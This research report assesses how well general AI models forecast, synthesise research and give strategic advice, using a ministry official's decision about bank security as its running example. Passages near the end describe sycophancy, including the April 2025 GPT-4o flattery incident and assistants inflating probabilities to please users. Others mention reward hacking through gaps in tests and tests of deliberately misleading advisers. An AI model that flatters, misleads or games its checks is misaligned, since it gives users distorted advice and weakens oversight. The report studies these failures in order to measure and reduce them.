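Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose a tool forecasts an 8% chance of a serious attack on a bank if the official's ministry orders emergency testing and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The higher figure doesn't mean that testing raises the risk, because ministries are more likely to order tests when they have seen signs of an attack. To decide whether to order testing, she needs to know what effect the order would have, and a good record on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't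 show that a system can estimate that effect.

Someone also has to decide what to ask. In Good Judgment's trials, frontier models wrote questions that relied on data that didn't exist, left it unclear what would count as a yes, or missed the political context that made a topic important. The company has a commercial reason to emphasise this weakness. Mantic's 45,000 practice questions also show that AI can write many questions clear enough to score, and training on them improved the model's forecasts on questions written by people. But a clear question can still be useless to a minister. The official has asked how likely a rival release is within six months. It may matter more whether her country's banks can repair their software faster than attackers find the flaws, and she won't learn that from a forecaster that answers only the questions it is given.

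## Research synthesis and strategic advice from general models

The ministry official's other two questions were whether models like Mythos help attackers more than defenders and what her ministry should do. Neither has a set date on which it will resolve. Researchers have repeatedly tested general models on questions like the first, but they know much less about how well models handle questions like the second.

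### How a deep research product works

AI companies sell research synthesis under the name "deep research". A user types a question and minutes later receives a long report with linked sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that every major provider of language models now offers such a mode. The companies built it for their customers, without needing a charity to prompt them. The redundancy objection's claim about willing buyers has largely come true for this function.

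Most products work in roughly the same way. The model first makes a plan. For the official's question, the plan might be to look separately at how fast models find flaws, how fast companies repair them, and what has happened in real attacks. The model then writes search queries for each part, opens promising pages and takes notes. What it reads often leads to further searches. Once it has enough material, it drafts the report, largely from its notes, and links each claim to a source, either while drafting or afterwards.

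Each step can introduce an error that later steps preserve. If the plan leaves out insurers' records of real attacks, the draft will lack them too, however well written it is. If a note drops the words "in a simulated network" from a finding, the report will make a false claim about real networks while citing the right paper. Some systems give the steps to separate agents, which makes the source of a mistake harder to find. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a way to trace such mistakes in three open-source systems by sampling sentences from every agent's output instead of checking only the final report.

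### Working links and unsupported claims

A citation can fail because the link is dead, the page is about something else, or the page covers the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for all three faults in *Cited but Not Verified*. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, ran the models in their own research software and had an AI judge compare each claim with the page it cited.

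For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the judge found that the cited sources supported only 39% of the claims from GPT-5 Mini, 48% from GPT-5.4 and 77% from Claude Opus 4.5, which did best. Suppose the official's main conclusion depends on four cited facts. Even with Claude Opus 4.5, the chance that the sources support all four is only about 35%, if the errors are independent.

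When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links stayed live and relevant. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine.

These figures probably make the reports look somewhat worse than they are. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the judge also failed uncertain cases. When a passage ended with a link, the software checked every preceding unlinked sentence against that page, even those the model had not taken from it. This rule penalises some writing styles more than others, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the general finding that a relevant link is weak evidence for a claim.

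Dead links are less common and much easier to fix. Rao and colleagues checked ten systems, mostly from 2025, and classified a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. By that measure, which would also count a real page that the archive never saved, OpenAI's deep research product invented 3.5% of its links and Google's invented 13.3%. The researchers then gave three models an 83-line link checker. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

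An AI company could easily add such a checker to its own product, so a business or charity is unlikely to last long by selling one. Checking whether a page supports a claim is harder, but Onweller and colleagues already did this automatically. A company could run a similar check before the customer sees the report. Its decision to do so depends on whether customers notice the errors, which are easy to miss when a link works and leads to a relevant page.

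### Studies the report never mentions

Missing studies are harder to spot than bad citations. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), a computer science benchmark, the best search agent found 31% of the relevant papers within its first 100 results, compared with 21% for the best method that searched only once. These results don't support the description in *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (2025) of deep research systems as particularly effective for systematic reviews that need exhaustive coverage, at least in computer science. The benchmark's lists of relevant papers were compiled automatically and may have missed some.

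Suppose 40 studies bear on the official's question and her report uses 12 of them. She loses little if the other 28 are similar to the 12, but if the search missed mostly studies of defenders because they use different vocabulary, she may get the wrong answer even if every citation is correct. Telling the system to search more won't necessarily fix this. *ScholarQuest* found that greater effort didn't consistently turn up better evidence, and in the PwC tests it led to more unsupported claims.

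Weighing evidence is even harder to test. If three small laboratory studies favour attackers and one large study of real companies favours defenders, a report could cite all four correctly and conclude, by three to one, that attackers benefit, although a good analyst might trust the large study more. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes how DeepResearch Bench, a widely used benchmark, grades reports on coverage, depth of analysis, following instructions and accurate citation. A grader might penalise the vote-counting under "depth", but no criterion directly measures how a report handles conflicting studies. None of the other tests described above measures this directly either, so the claim that general models weigh evidence well is mostly untested.

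### General agents against specialised literature tools

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) made a well-controlled comparison of 57 agents on scientific tasks. The general agents ran in a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. Many of the specialised systems searched the same collection of papers as the general agents, so access to better papers doesn't explain most of the differences. The table gives the best score for each kind of agent. The general agent used GPT-5 except in the last row, where it used the older o3.

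| Task | Best specialised system | Best general ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find papers that match a difficult description | 39.7 | 26.4 |
| Find the paper that answers a biology question | 90.7 | 82.7 |
| Write a cited report on a computer science question | 87.9 | 79.8 |
| Answer a multiple-choice biology question from papers | 74.7 | 82.7 |
| Fill in a table comparing several papers | 42.9 | 32.9 |

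The specialised systems clearly led on difficult searches, reports and tables. The two biology results come from only 75 questions each, so chance could explain either gap. OpenAI's deep research product scored 79.4 on reports, about the same as GPT-5 in the plain loop. Better citations accounted for most of the specialised systems' lead on reports.

That lead was shrinking. The general agent's reports scored 66.4 with o3, more than 21 points behind the best specialised system, but GPT-5 cut the gap to 8 points. GPT-5 didn't help Asta Scholar QA, the leading specialised tool, which scored 85.9 with it and 87.7 with the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for simple loops like ReAct. They write that workflows built for one application may lose value if that trend continues. This admission is somewhat more credible because they work for Ai2,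 the research institute that makes the Asta tools. Ai2 has since tested GPT-5.5 and other newer models (*AstaBench update*, 2026), so the 2025 ranking may be out of date.

An older specialised system has already lost its lead over general models. *OpenScholar* (2024) introduced a system that outperformed the general models of the time at answering questions from scientific papers. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research* (2026), GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its research citations, while OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did. Yet in the 2025 comparison, the version built on OpenScholar's own small model scored 58.0 for its reports, almost 22 points below GPT-5 in a plain loop. It was still much cheaper, at less than half a cent per answer against about 37 cents.

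More recent evidence favours specialised tools. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared literature reviews in pairs. Open Deep Research, apparently a later version of the program that Lance Martin had to rebuild when models improved, scored about 270 to 390 rating points above the average general agent, depending on the criterion. The best general agent may have been much closer. Open Deep Research still scored 12 to 144 points below human drafts. If the ratings work like those in chess, experts would prefer the human draft between 52% and 70% of the time.

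Specialised synthesis tools have therefore kept some advantage, but only if their makers rebuilt them. This doesn't necessarily count against the redundancy objection, because companies may rebuild the tools for commercial reasons. Elicit and SciSpace, two of the three leading report-writers in the 2025 comparison, were products of outside companies, and tools that companies build for paying scientists arrive by default. The objection is weaker for subjects with few paying customers. These tests mostly cover computer science and biology, where papers are plentiful and easy to search, whereas the official also needs unpublished incident reports and regulators' findings.

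### The same question to a synthesis tool and an adviser

Suppose the official asks both a synthesis tool and a strategic adviser whether her ministry should order every large bank to test its systems within 60 days. The table shows hypothetical statements from their answers.

| Tool | Statement | How the ministry could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | A trial at 12 banks found flaws that earlier tests had missed | Open the cited study |
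| Synthesis | Most studies find that attackers gain more at first | Search independently and compare the lists |
| Synthesis | The two studies that disagree used weaker models | Have a specialist read them |
| Adviser | There is a 70% chance of a rival release within six months | Score it later, along with many similar forecasts |
| Adviser | Each bank will need about five weeks | Ask the banks, or try it at one |
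| Adviser | Testing now will cut the risk of a serious attack by a third | No direct check, since the ministry can't see what would have happened otherwise |
| Adviser | The disruption is worth it | No fact can settle this, so the minister must decide |

The official could check much of the first answer in an afternoon. Some statements in the second are just as easy to check, but the recommendation depends mainly on its last two statements. The recommendation also depends on the synthesis, so a missing study could skew both answers in the same direction. And if the official has let slip which option she prefers, the adviser may recommend it for that reason.

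She can reduce the problem by asking the adviser to separate its forecasts, factual assumptions and value judgments, as the table does. A general assistant can already do this without special software. But she still won't know how often its recommendations are good, and a well-organised answer may make her overconfident.

### Six days of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on a task that required much of the judgment an adviser needs. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write its own paper. The original researchers, who had spent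 months on the same questions, then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is given data that no longer resemble its training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and were impressed by the literature reviews. They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

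The agents went wrong mostly in deciding what to do next. The agent on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, using small tests and artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had 110 hours left in which to start again. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

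Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults the human graders later found. But the reviewer listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit. They were honest about their results, though, and dropped attractive claims when their own tests contradicted them.

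Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, to check whether their scaffolding had caused the first agent's faults. The new agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all of it in just over two days, but it repeated most of the other faults. It improved on the first agent in one respect, by finding a dataset with real changes in it.

Two questions give little evidence of how often agents fail. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's co-authors estimated an agent's chance of producing an acceptable paper, and their median guess was 30%. If that was right, two rejections in a row would happen 49% of the time. Even with a 50% success rate, they would happen a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative, because they show capable agents failing for similar reasons on different questions, with resources left over.

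The grading has weaknesses too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approaches, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to submit a paper, so an agent with nothing worth publishing couldn't say so. These weaknesses don't make it likely that the papers were good, since the AI reviewer also faulted them, but other graders might have explained the failures differently. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an early idea.

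An adviser to the ministry could fail in the same way. It might dismiss early access to the rival model after a brief search, settle on immediate testing, and answer every objection by adding a caveat. The official would then receive a long, honest document that supports a poor choice. The analogy is limited, because choosing between three policy options is a much shorter task than inventing a new method. Later models may also do better, and the researchers plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5.

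### Judging arguments that have no agreed answer

Advice also depends on telling good arguments from bad ones when no experiment can settle the matter. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models do this. They collected 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, AI safety and voting systems, rated them by hand, and compared their ratings with the models'.

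One of the arguments tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and it concludes that he ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 gave the objection 0.9 and praised it as insightful. The researchers found this error fairly typical, in that the model reached the wrong conclusion without much thinking.

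Stronger models generally did better. The main measure penalises a model for putting two critiques in the wrong order, and the penalty is larger when the human ratings are further apart. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, GPT-4o had 0.146 and GPT-5 had 0.080. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. It slightly lowered the error for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.090 to 0.086) and slightly raised it for Claude Sonnet 4 (0.098 to 0.112). Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to rating critiques.

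The dataset includes no model later than GPT-5, and one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of it. A model could also do well for the wrong reason, because the researchers' own long critiques were almost always good and the AI-written ones were more often weak. The results make it plausible that general progress improves this kind of judgment, but they don't show whether the best models of 2026 are good enough to advise anyone.

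Extra rounds of criticism don't reliably help either. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a model look for exceptions to a definition and another repair it, over thousands of cycles. If a lie is defined as "a false statement", for example, an honest mistake is an exception, and the repair might add an intention to deceive. Over many rounds the definitions got longer but not more accurate, much as the research agents' papers filled up with caveats. An AI judge also accepted about twice as many of the exceptions as human experts did. Anyone using one model to grade another's advice should expect the grades to be too generous until they have checked them against human grades.

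### Trials in business and the gap in policy

The most direct test of AI advice would be to give it to some decision-makers and not others, then compare their results. Otis and colleagues did this with entrepreneurs in Kenya, in a field experiment cited in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), and found that generative AI had an uneven effect on their performance. *GenAI in Entrepreneurship* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI tools matched human entrepreneurs at generating and evaluating business strategies. The two findings are compatible, since a strategy can seem good without making every business that receives it more successful.

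Such trials work because there are many small businesses and each has a profit to measure. A researcher can't randomly assign advice to 300 finance ministries facing the same crisis. Good measurements of policy advice are scarce, and none of the studies above provides one.

Kirgis and colleagues' method could fill part of the gap. A ministry that has spent months on a confidential policy review could give the same question to an AI adviser before publishing anything, then have its analysts grade the answer. Ideally, they would grade human and AI answers without knowing which was which. This would measure whether experts find the advice sound, not whether it leads to good outcomes. Still, 50 such cases from several governments would be far better than the present evidence.

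Until somebody collects scores for strategic advice, neither side of the redundancy debate can be confident about it. Supporters of the objection can point to rising scores on related tasks, but they have no advice scores to project forward, so they can't say when a general model will be adequate. Makers of forecasting tools could show that their software improved the same model's score by several points per question, but the builders of a specialised adviser have no comparable way to show a ministry that theirs gives better advice than the assistant it already has.

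## Does judgment improve as fast as coding?

The shortage of scores for strategic advice affects training as well as testing. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a computer checks a model's answers, and the training procedure uses the results to adjust the model. Where nobody can check the answers, developers need a substitute.

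### Learning from a test

Suppose a developer is training a model to write a program that sorts payments by date. The model makes eight attempts, and an automatic test gives 1 to each program that works and 0 to each that doesn't. If two work, the average score is 0.25. A common training procedure subtracts this average from each score, so the two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successes more likely and those like the failures less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

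*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. In all of them, a program can check an answer without relying on anyone's opinion. The main weakness is that an answer may pass the check without being correct, for example by exploiting gaps in the tests used to check code.

The ministry official's memo on bank testing has no such check, and a forecast has one only after a wait.

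### One round a year

If a test takes one minute, a developer could in principle run 525,600 rounds of attempt, test and adjustment in a year, each building on the last, though real training is slower because the attempts and adjustments also take time. If the test is whether a one-year forecast came true, there is time for only one round in the same year.

The developer can ask many questions at once, but this helps less if the outcomes are correlated. Suppose the official asks whether each of 1,000 banks will suffer a serious attack within a year. Most of the answers may depend on whether a rival company releases a model like Mythos. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions give about as much information about a forecaster's average accuracy as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 questions give about as much information as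 10 independent ones, and so do 10,000 questions. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 questions give about as much as 91 independent ones.

The formula only roughly estimates how much a model can learn, but it shows why a developer should spread questions over many subjects and periods. Even then, the model can't use this year's results to improve its one-year forecasts until next year.

### Reed's argument about practice

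In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) bases a broader argument on the need for feedback. Reed thinks that once AI systems can do AI research, they will mostly get better at their own tests, whereas many people expect them to soon surpass humans at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Reed begins by claiming that models become good at what they practise. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, says each task takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to fix one failure seen in a frontier model. Reed takes this as a sign that skills don't transfer easily from one task to another.

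He also argues that models have little to practise on for most tasks. Programming is largely text, and the internet contains a vast amount of it. For most other work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing it, so even a model that learned far more from each example would have no examples to learn from. He says Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

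Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. First, AI researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulated task rewarded the right thing. Even in coding, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose when they see a new product. He concludes that broad competence will come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

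Reed calls part of this a guess and warns readers of "bombastic claims". One reader replied that a model's ability to generalise may jump after enough training, and that companies will keep collecting data from the industries where AI is easiest to use. AI forecasters' progress also suggests that models can learn some judgment from text that mostly describes events, although forecasting has unusually good feedback.

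If Reed is even partly right, automated programming will not by itself supply the missing reasoning tools. An AI system might write the software for a policy adviser in a day and have nothing to train its judgment on. But his argument isn't a reason to favour charities over companies, because AI companies would get much of the practice their systems need from ordinary customers. They would lack it mainly where customers are few or keep their records private, and both are true of finance ministries.

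### How far reasoning skills transfer

The opposing view is that a model trained on checkable problems learns habits useful everywhere, such as testing its own steps and noticing contradictions. Its legal or strategic judgment could then improve even without a way to check answers in those fields.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, give this view its best experimental support. They trained copies of one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its average score on mathematics rose from 27.7 to 53.8, and its average on four tasks unrelated to mathematics, including conversation and following instructions, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. Another copy was trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and its average on those four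 tasks fell to 21.1. The effect on other tasks therefore depended on the training method. But all four tasks had answers that a computer could mark, and none resembled a choice between policies.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested subjects closer to professional judgment. They compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9% on the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.2% on others. They also trained a small model on mathematics, code or general knowledge alone. Skills carried over between mathematics and code but not to legal, financial and medical questions. Training on the less structured subjects, however, also helped with mathematics and code.

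*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry after training a small model on 5,000 prompts at a time. Training on mathematics with an answer checker raised the model's score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.8. Some of the gain transferred to open-ended questions, where an AI judge preferred the model's replies to a reference model's 29.9% of the time, up from 4.3%. But a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model that predicts human preferences, reached 61.2% and improved the mathematics score almost as much, to 79.2. These percentages measure the judge's preferences, which may not match which replies were true.

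Results on social and subjective tasks are also mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models with this kind of training are more reliable on tests that require inferring what other people believe, though the training may have made an existing ability more consistent rather than adding a new one. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), reasoning before answering helped a model that was weak at mathematics on every task, but it helped a model that was stronger at mathematics on some tasks and hurt it on others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers one explanation. In its controlled experiments, a model learned a sound strategy for familiar problems but switched to a worse one when the problems changed.

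Most of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, which developers train on many subjects at once. The experiments show that transfer can fail, but not how often it fails in the best models. The frontier results reported earlier are more encouraging, since newer models forecast live events and rated arguments better than older ones. Judgment clearly improves with general progress, but probably more slowly than coding, especially where nobody can check the answers, though there is no common scale for comparing the two rates.

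### Practice questions from old news

One way to get more feedback is to have AI write forecasting questions and look up the answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered waiting for events too slow, so in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* they made questions from published news. One model wrote about 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles. Another discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer and removed hints from the rest, which left 52,183.

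Before cleaning, more than 40% of the questions selected for the final set contained the answer in their own wording. When the researchers trained a model on uncleaned questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for such hints. A small model trained on the cleaned questions was competitive with much larger ones.

AI can also resolve questions about future events once the outcomes are known. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a system write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, and that about 95% of the resolutions were correct.

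Training on such questions can help a lot. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,120 of them. Its Brier score on 293 questions written by people improved from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model seven times larger scored 0.211. The researchers' company provides a platform for generating this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model to search for its own evidence. It roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 in the same software at about 5% of the cost.

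The questions cover only short periods, though. Turtel and colleagues used questions that ran for days to several weeks, and the median length in each of the three question sets in *AlphaBet* (2026) was between 6 and 10 days. Training by Chandak and colleagues made a model's forecasts of events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, but forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong.

### How the future leaks into the past

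Past-casting works only if the forecaster can't see what happened later, but web search can reveal it. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of them, the search returned at least one page with important later information, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. A model's Brier score was 0.24 when it forecast from leak-free pages and improved to 0.10 when the pages had strong leaks. A developer who missed the leaks might greatly overestimate how well the model forecasts.

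A search limited to old pages can still reveal later events, because publishers update those pages and sidebars link to new stories. The order of the results can reveal them too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a search restricted to 2022 still uses today's search engine, whose ranking reflects what later became important. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences, including a second model that checks for leaks and a block on websites that publish the outcomes. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search and used monthly copies of news sites made at the time.

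Later information is harder to remove from the model's memory. As *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains, a model asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 may reproduce the answer from its training text if that text runs past 2023. Developers can avoid this by using only events from after the training text ends, but then they can't test long forecasts. If the text ends in January and the test takes place in October, no question can run for more than about nine months. Old questions also become less useful for testing new models, whose training text may contain the answers.

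A model trained only on older text would allow tests of longer-range forecasts. If its text ended in 2015, it could make a five-year forecast that a developer could score immediately. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggested training a model on text in date order, so that each copy saved along the way would contain information only up to a certain date. The developer would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, without knowing whether the order would weaken the model.

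Researchers have made small models whose training data stops at a strict cutoff date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and each round of training took about 2,000 hours on a specialised chip. They have 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal values), far fewer than frontier models, so a method that fails on them might still work on a better model. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found that a dated model did about as well as leading undated ones at predicting next-day share returns from news. Knowledge of later events therefore mattered little in that task, though it could matter much more for a famous election. The same group's *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be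 without that knowledge.

### Experts, self-play and help with checking

Finnveden expected that developers would have no outcomes to train on for forecasts of more than a year, and would rely on human feedback instead. He proposed that they use forecasts of 1 to 12 months to learn which kinds of argument tend to succeed, describe these in terms people can understand, and use the findings to guide feedback on longer forecasts. However, a kind of argument that works for forecasts of a few months, such as an argument from analogy, may fail for forecasts of a decade.

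Records of experts' notes and discussions could supply some of the steps that Reed finds missing from the internet, including ideas the experts dropped. But a model trained to imitate these records might also copy the experts' mistakes. Imitation also damaged the model's other skills in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. That model imitated another model's solutions, though, and human records might have a different effect.

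In self-play, a model creates its own problems or competes against copies of itself, as AlphaGo did. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes ways to reward a model on problems without a known answer, including rewarding the answer that most of its attempts reach. But if 12 of 16 attempts make the same mistake, the model is rewarded for that mistake. Social games that involve negotiation or bluffing do have winners, but *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may memorise a game's conventions or exploit one opponent's habits. The paper therefore tests models on new games against unfamiliar opponents. A model that passed these tests would still have learned about games, not about subjects such as bank regulation.

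Scalable oversight is a group of methods that help people check answers they couldn't have produced themselves. One AI might break an argument into small steps for a person to spot-check, while another looks for errors. But the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training can make a model's answers more accurate without making them depend on its written reasoning.

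Finnveden wanted tests in which some AI advisers try to mislead people as subtly as possible. If people can't tell which advisers are misleading them, they shouldn't rely on such advice about long-term questions. These tests take time because people already know how recent events turned out, so they can't be tested on forecasting them.

The table gives a rough judgment of which methods need deliberate work now.

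| Method | Would AI companies do it anyway? | What needs calendar time? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic questions | Mostly, since forecasting has paying customers | Waiting for outcomes, if the events are still to come |
| Past-casting | Probably, for short forecasts | Saving dated copies of web pages before they change |
| Training in date order | Less likely, since most customers want current knowledge | Little, once dated text exists |
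| Expert records | Yes for lucrative professions, less so for public policy | Almost all of it |
| Self-play | Yes, since it could improve many skills | Very little |
| Scalable oversight | Partly; Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had teams in 2024 | Trials with people, especially on forecasts |

Charity money is best spent on dated archives, records of policy work and trials with human forecasters. Future AI systems could analyse all three quickly, but they couldn't go back and save a web page or record a meeting. Archives are already getting harder to build. Chandak and colleagues found that Reuters and the Associated Press had blocked collection of their articles, even for the public archive the researchers used.

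### When convincing answers replace true ones

If developers can't measure the truth, they may train a tool on what people find convincing. Forethought calls the resulting danger "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth without their noticing, even if the AI has no hidden aims.

Suppose the ministry's analysts approve 70% of sound memos but 80% of memos that leave out awkward evidence and therefore read more smoothly. Training the tool on their approval will push it towards leaving out such evidence. The approval rate will rise, so the tool will seem to have improved.

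A lack of ground truth can also stop a tool from improving, which is less dangerous because users can see its limits. The risk is greater when training makes a tool impressive but optimizes for the wrong target. Forecasting is partly protected because outcomes reveal mistakes, but this helps very little with forecasts that span decades. Forethought's most extreme example is a decision about whether digital minds are conscious. People who trusted a mistaken tool might hand the future to minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

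If AI judges replace people, someone still has to make sure that the judges' errors shrink from one generation to the next. Forethought has no clear solution and recommends studying how current tools fail.

The ministry could start by testing its own graders, mixing memos that contain deliberate errors in with sound ones to see how often the graders approve a convincing mistake. If they approved the faulty memos as often as the sound ones, training a tool on their grades would make the tool more persuasive without improving its advice.

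## What chat assistants can judge and what they say by default

AI companies already train chat assistants partly on their customers' approval, so they have the same problem as a ministry whose analysts approve convincing mistakes, but on a far larger scale. This training can widen the elicitation gap. General progress can therefore improve a model's judgment without improving the answers people get from it, which complicates the redundancy objection.

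### One question, three gaps

Suppose the official's ministry plans to spend nine months building a secure system for banks to report software flaws. About 30% of similar projects finish on time. She shows the plan to a chat assistant.

She may not ask for what would be useful, a problem we call the asking gap. If she writes "please improve this timetable", the assistant tidies the milestones and adds a list of risks. It might have given her a good estimate if she had asked for the probability of finishing on time and the best argument that the project will be late.

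Suppose she does ask for a probability, but mentions that her team is proud of the plan and the minister is keen on it. The assistant praises the plan and gives it a 75% chance. If she had presented it as another department's plan, the same model might have answered 40%. This is a habit gap, because post-training has taught the model a habit that distorts its answer. Habitual hedging has a similar effect, because a phrase like "ambitious but achievable" could mean almost any probability.

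Even a neutral question may get a poor answer if there is an effort gap, meaning that the product does too little work to answer it. A model answering in a few seconds can use only what it retains from training about government software projects. A better answer might require searching for records of comparable systems and making several separate estimates.

The habit gap could make her estimate much less accurate. If the true chance is 30%, an estimate of 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, while the flattering estimate of 75% has an expected score of 0.41 (lower is better).

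| Gap | How she can test for it | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Ask for a probability and the best counter-argument | The user, or a product that volunteers them |
| Habit | Ask again as if the plan were someone else's | Mostly the developer, through post-training |
| Effort | Ask again with search and more reasoning | Anyone who will pay for the computation |

If none of these tests changes a bad answer, the model may lack the ability or the information. The gaps can also overlap. For example, a model that flatters a user may search for longer and only find more reasons to agree with her.

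### How ratings come to reward agreement

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model for ordinary conversation, they combine several signals to rate its replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists signals for whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's published rules for its models, and appeal to users.

The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose an honest reply about the ministry's project scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up a fifth of the rating, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The two replies tie when approval makes up 37.5%.

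This can happen even when users don't want flattery. The official rates the reply within a minute, nine months before she learns whether the project was late. When she rates it, she may sincerely think the reassuring reply was better.

This happened in public after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of those changes was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

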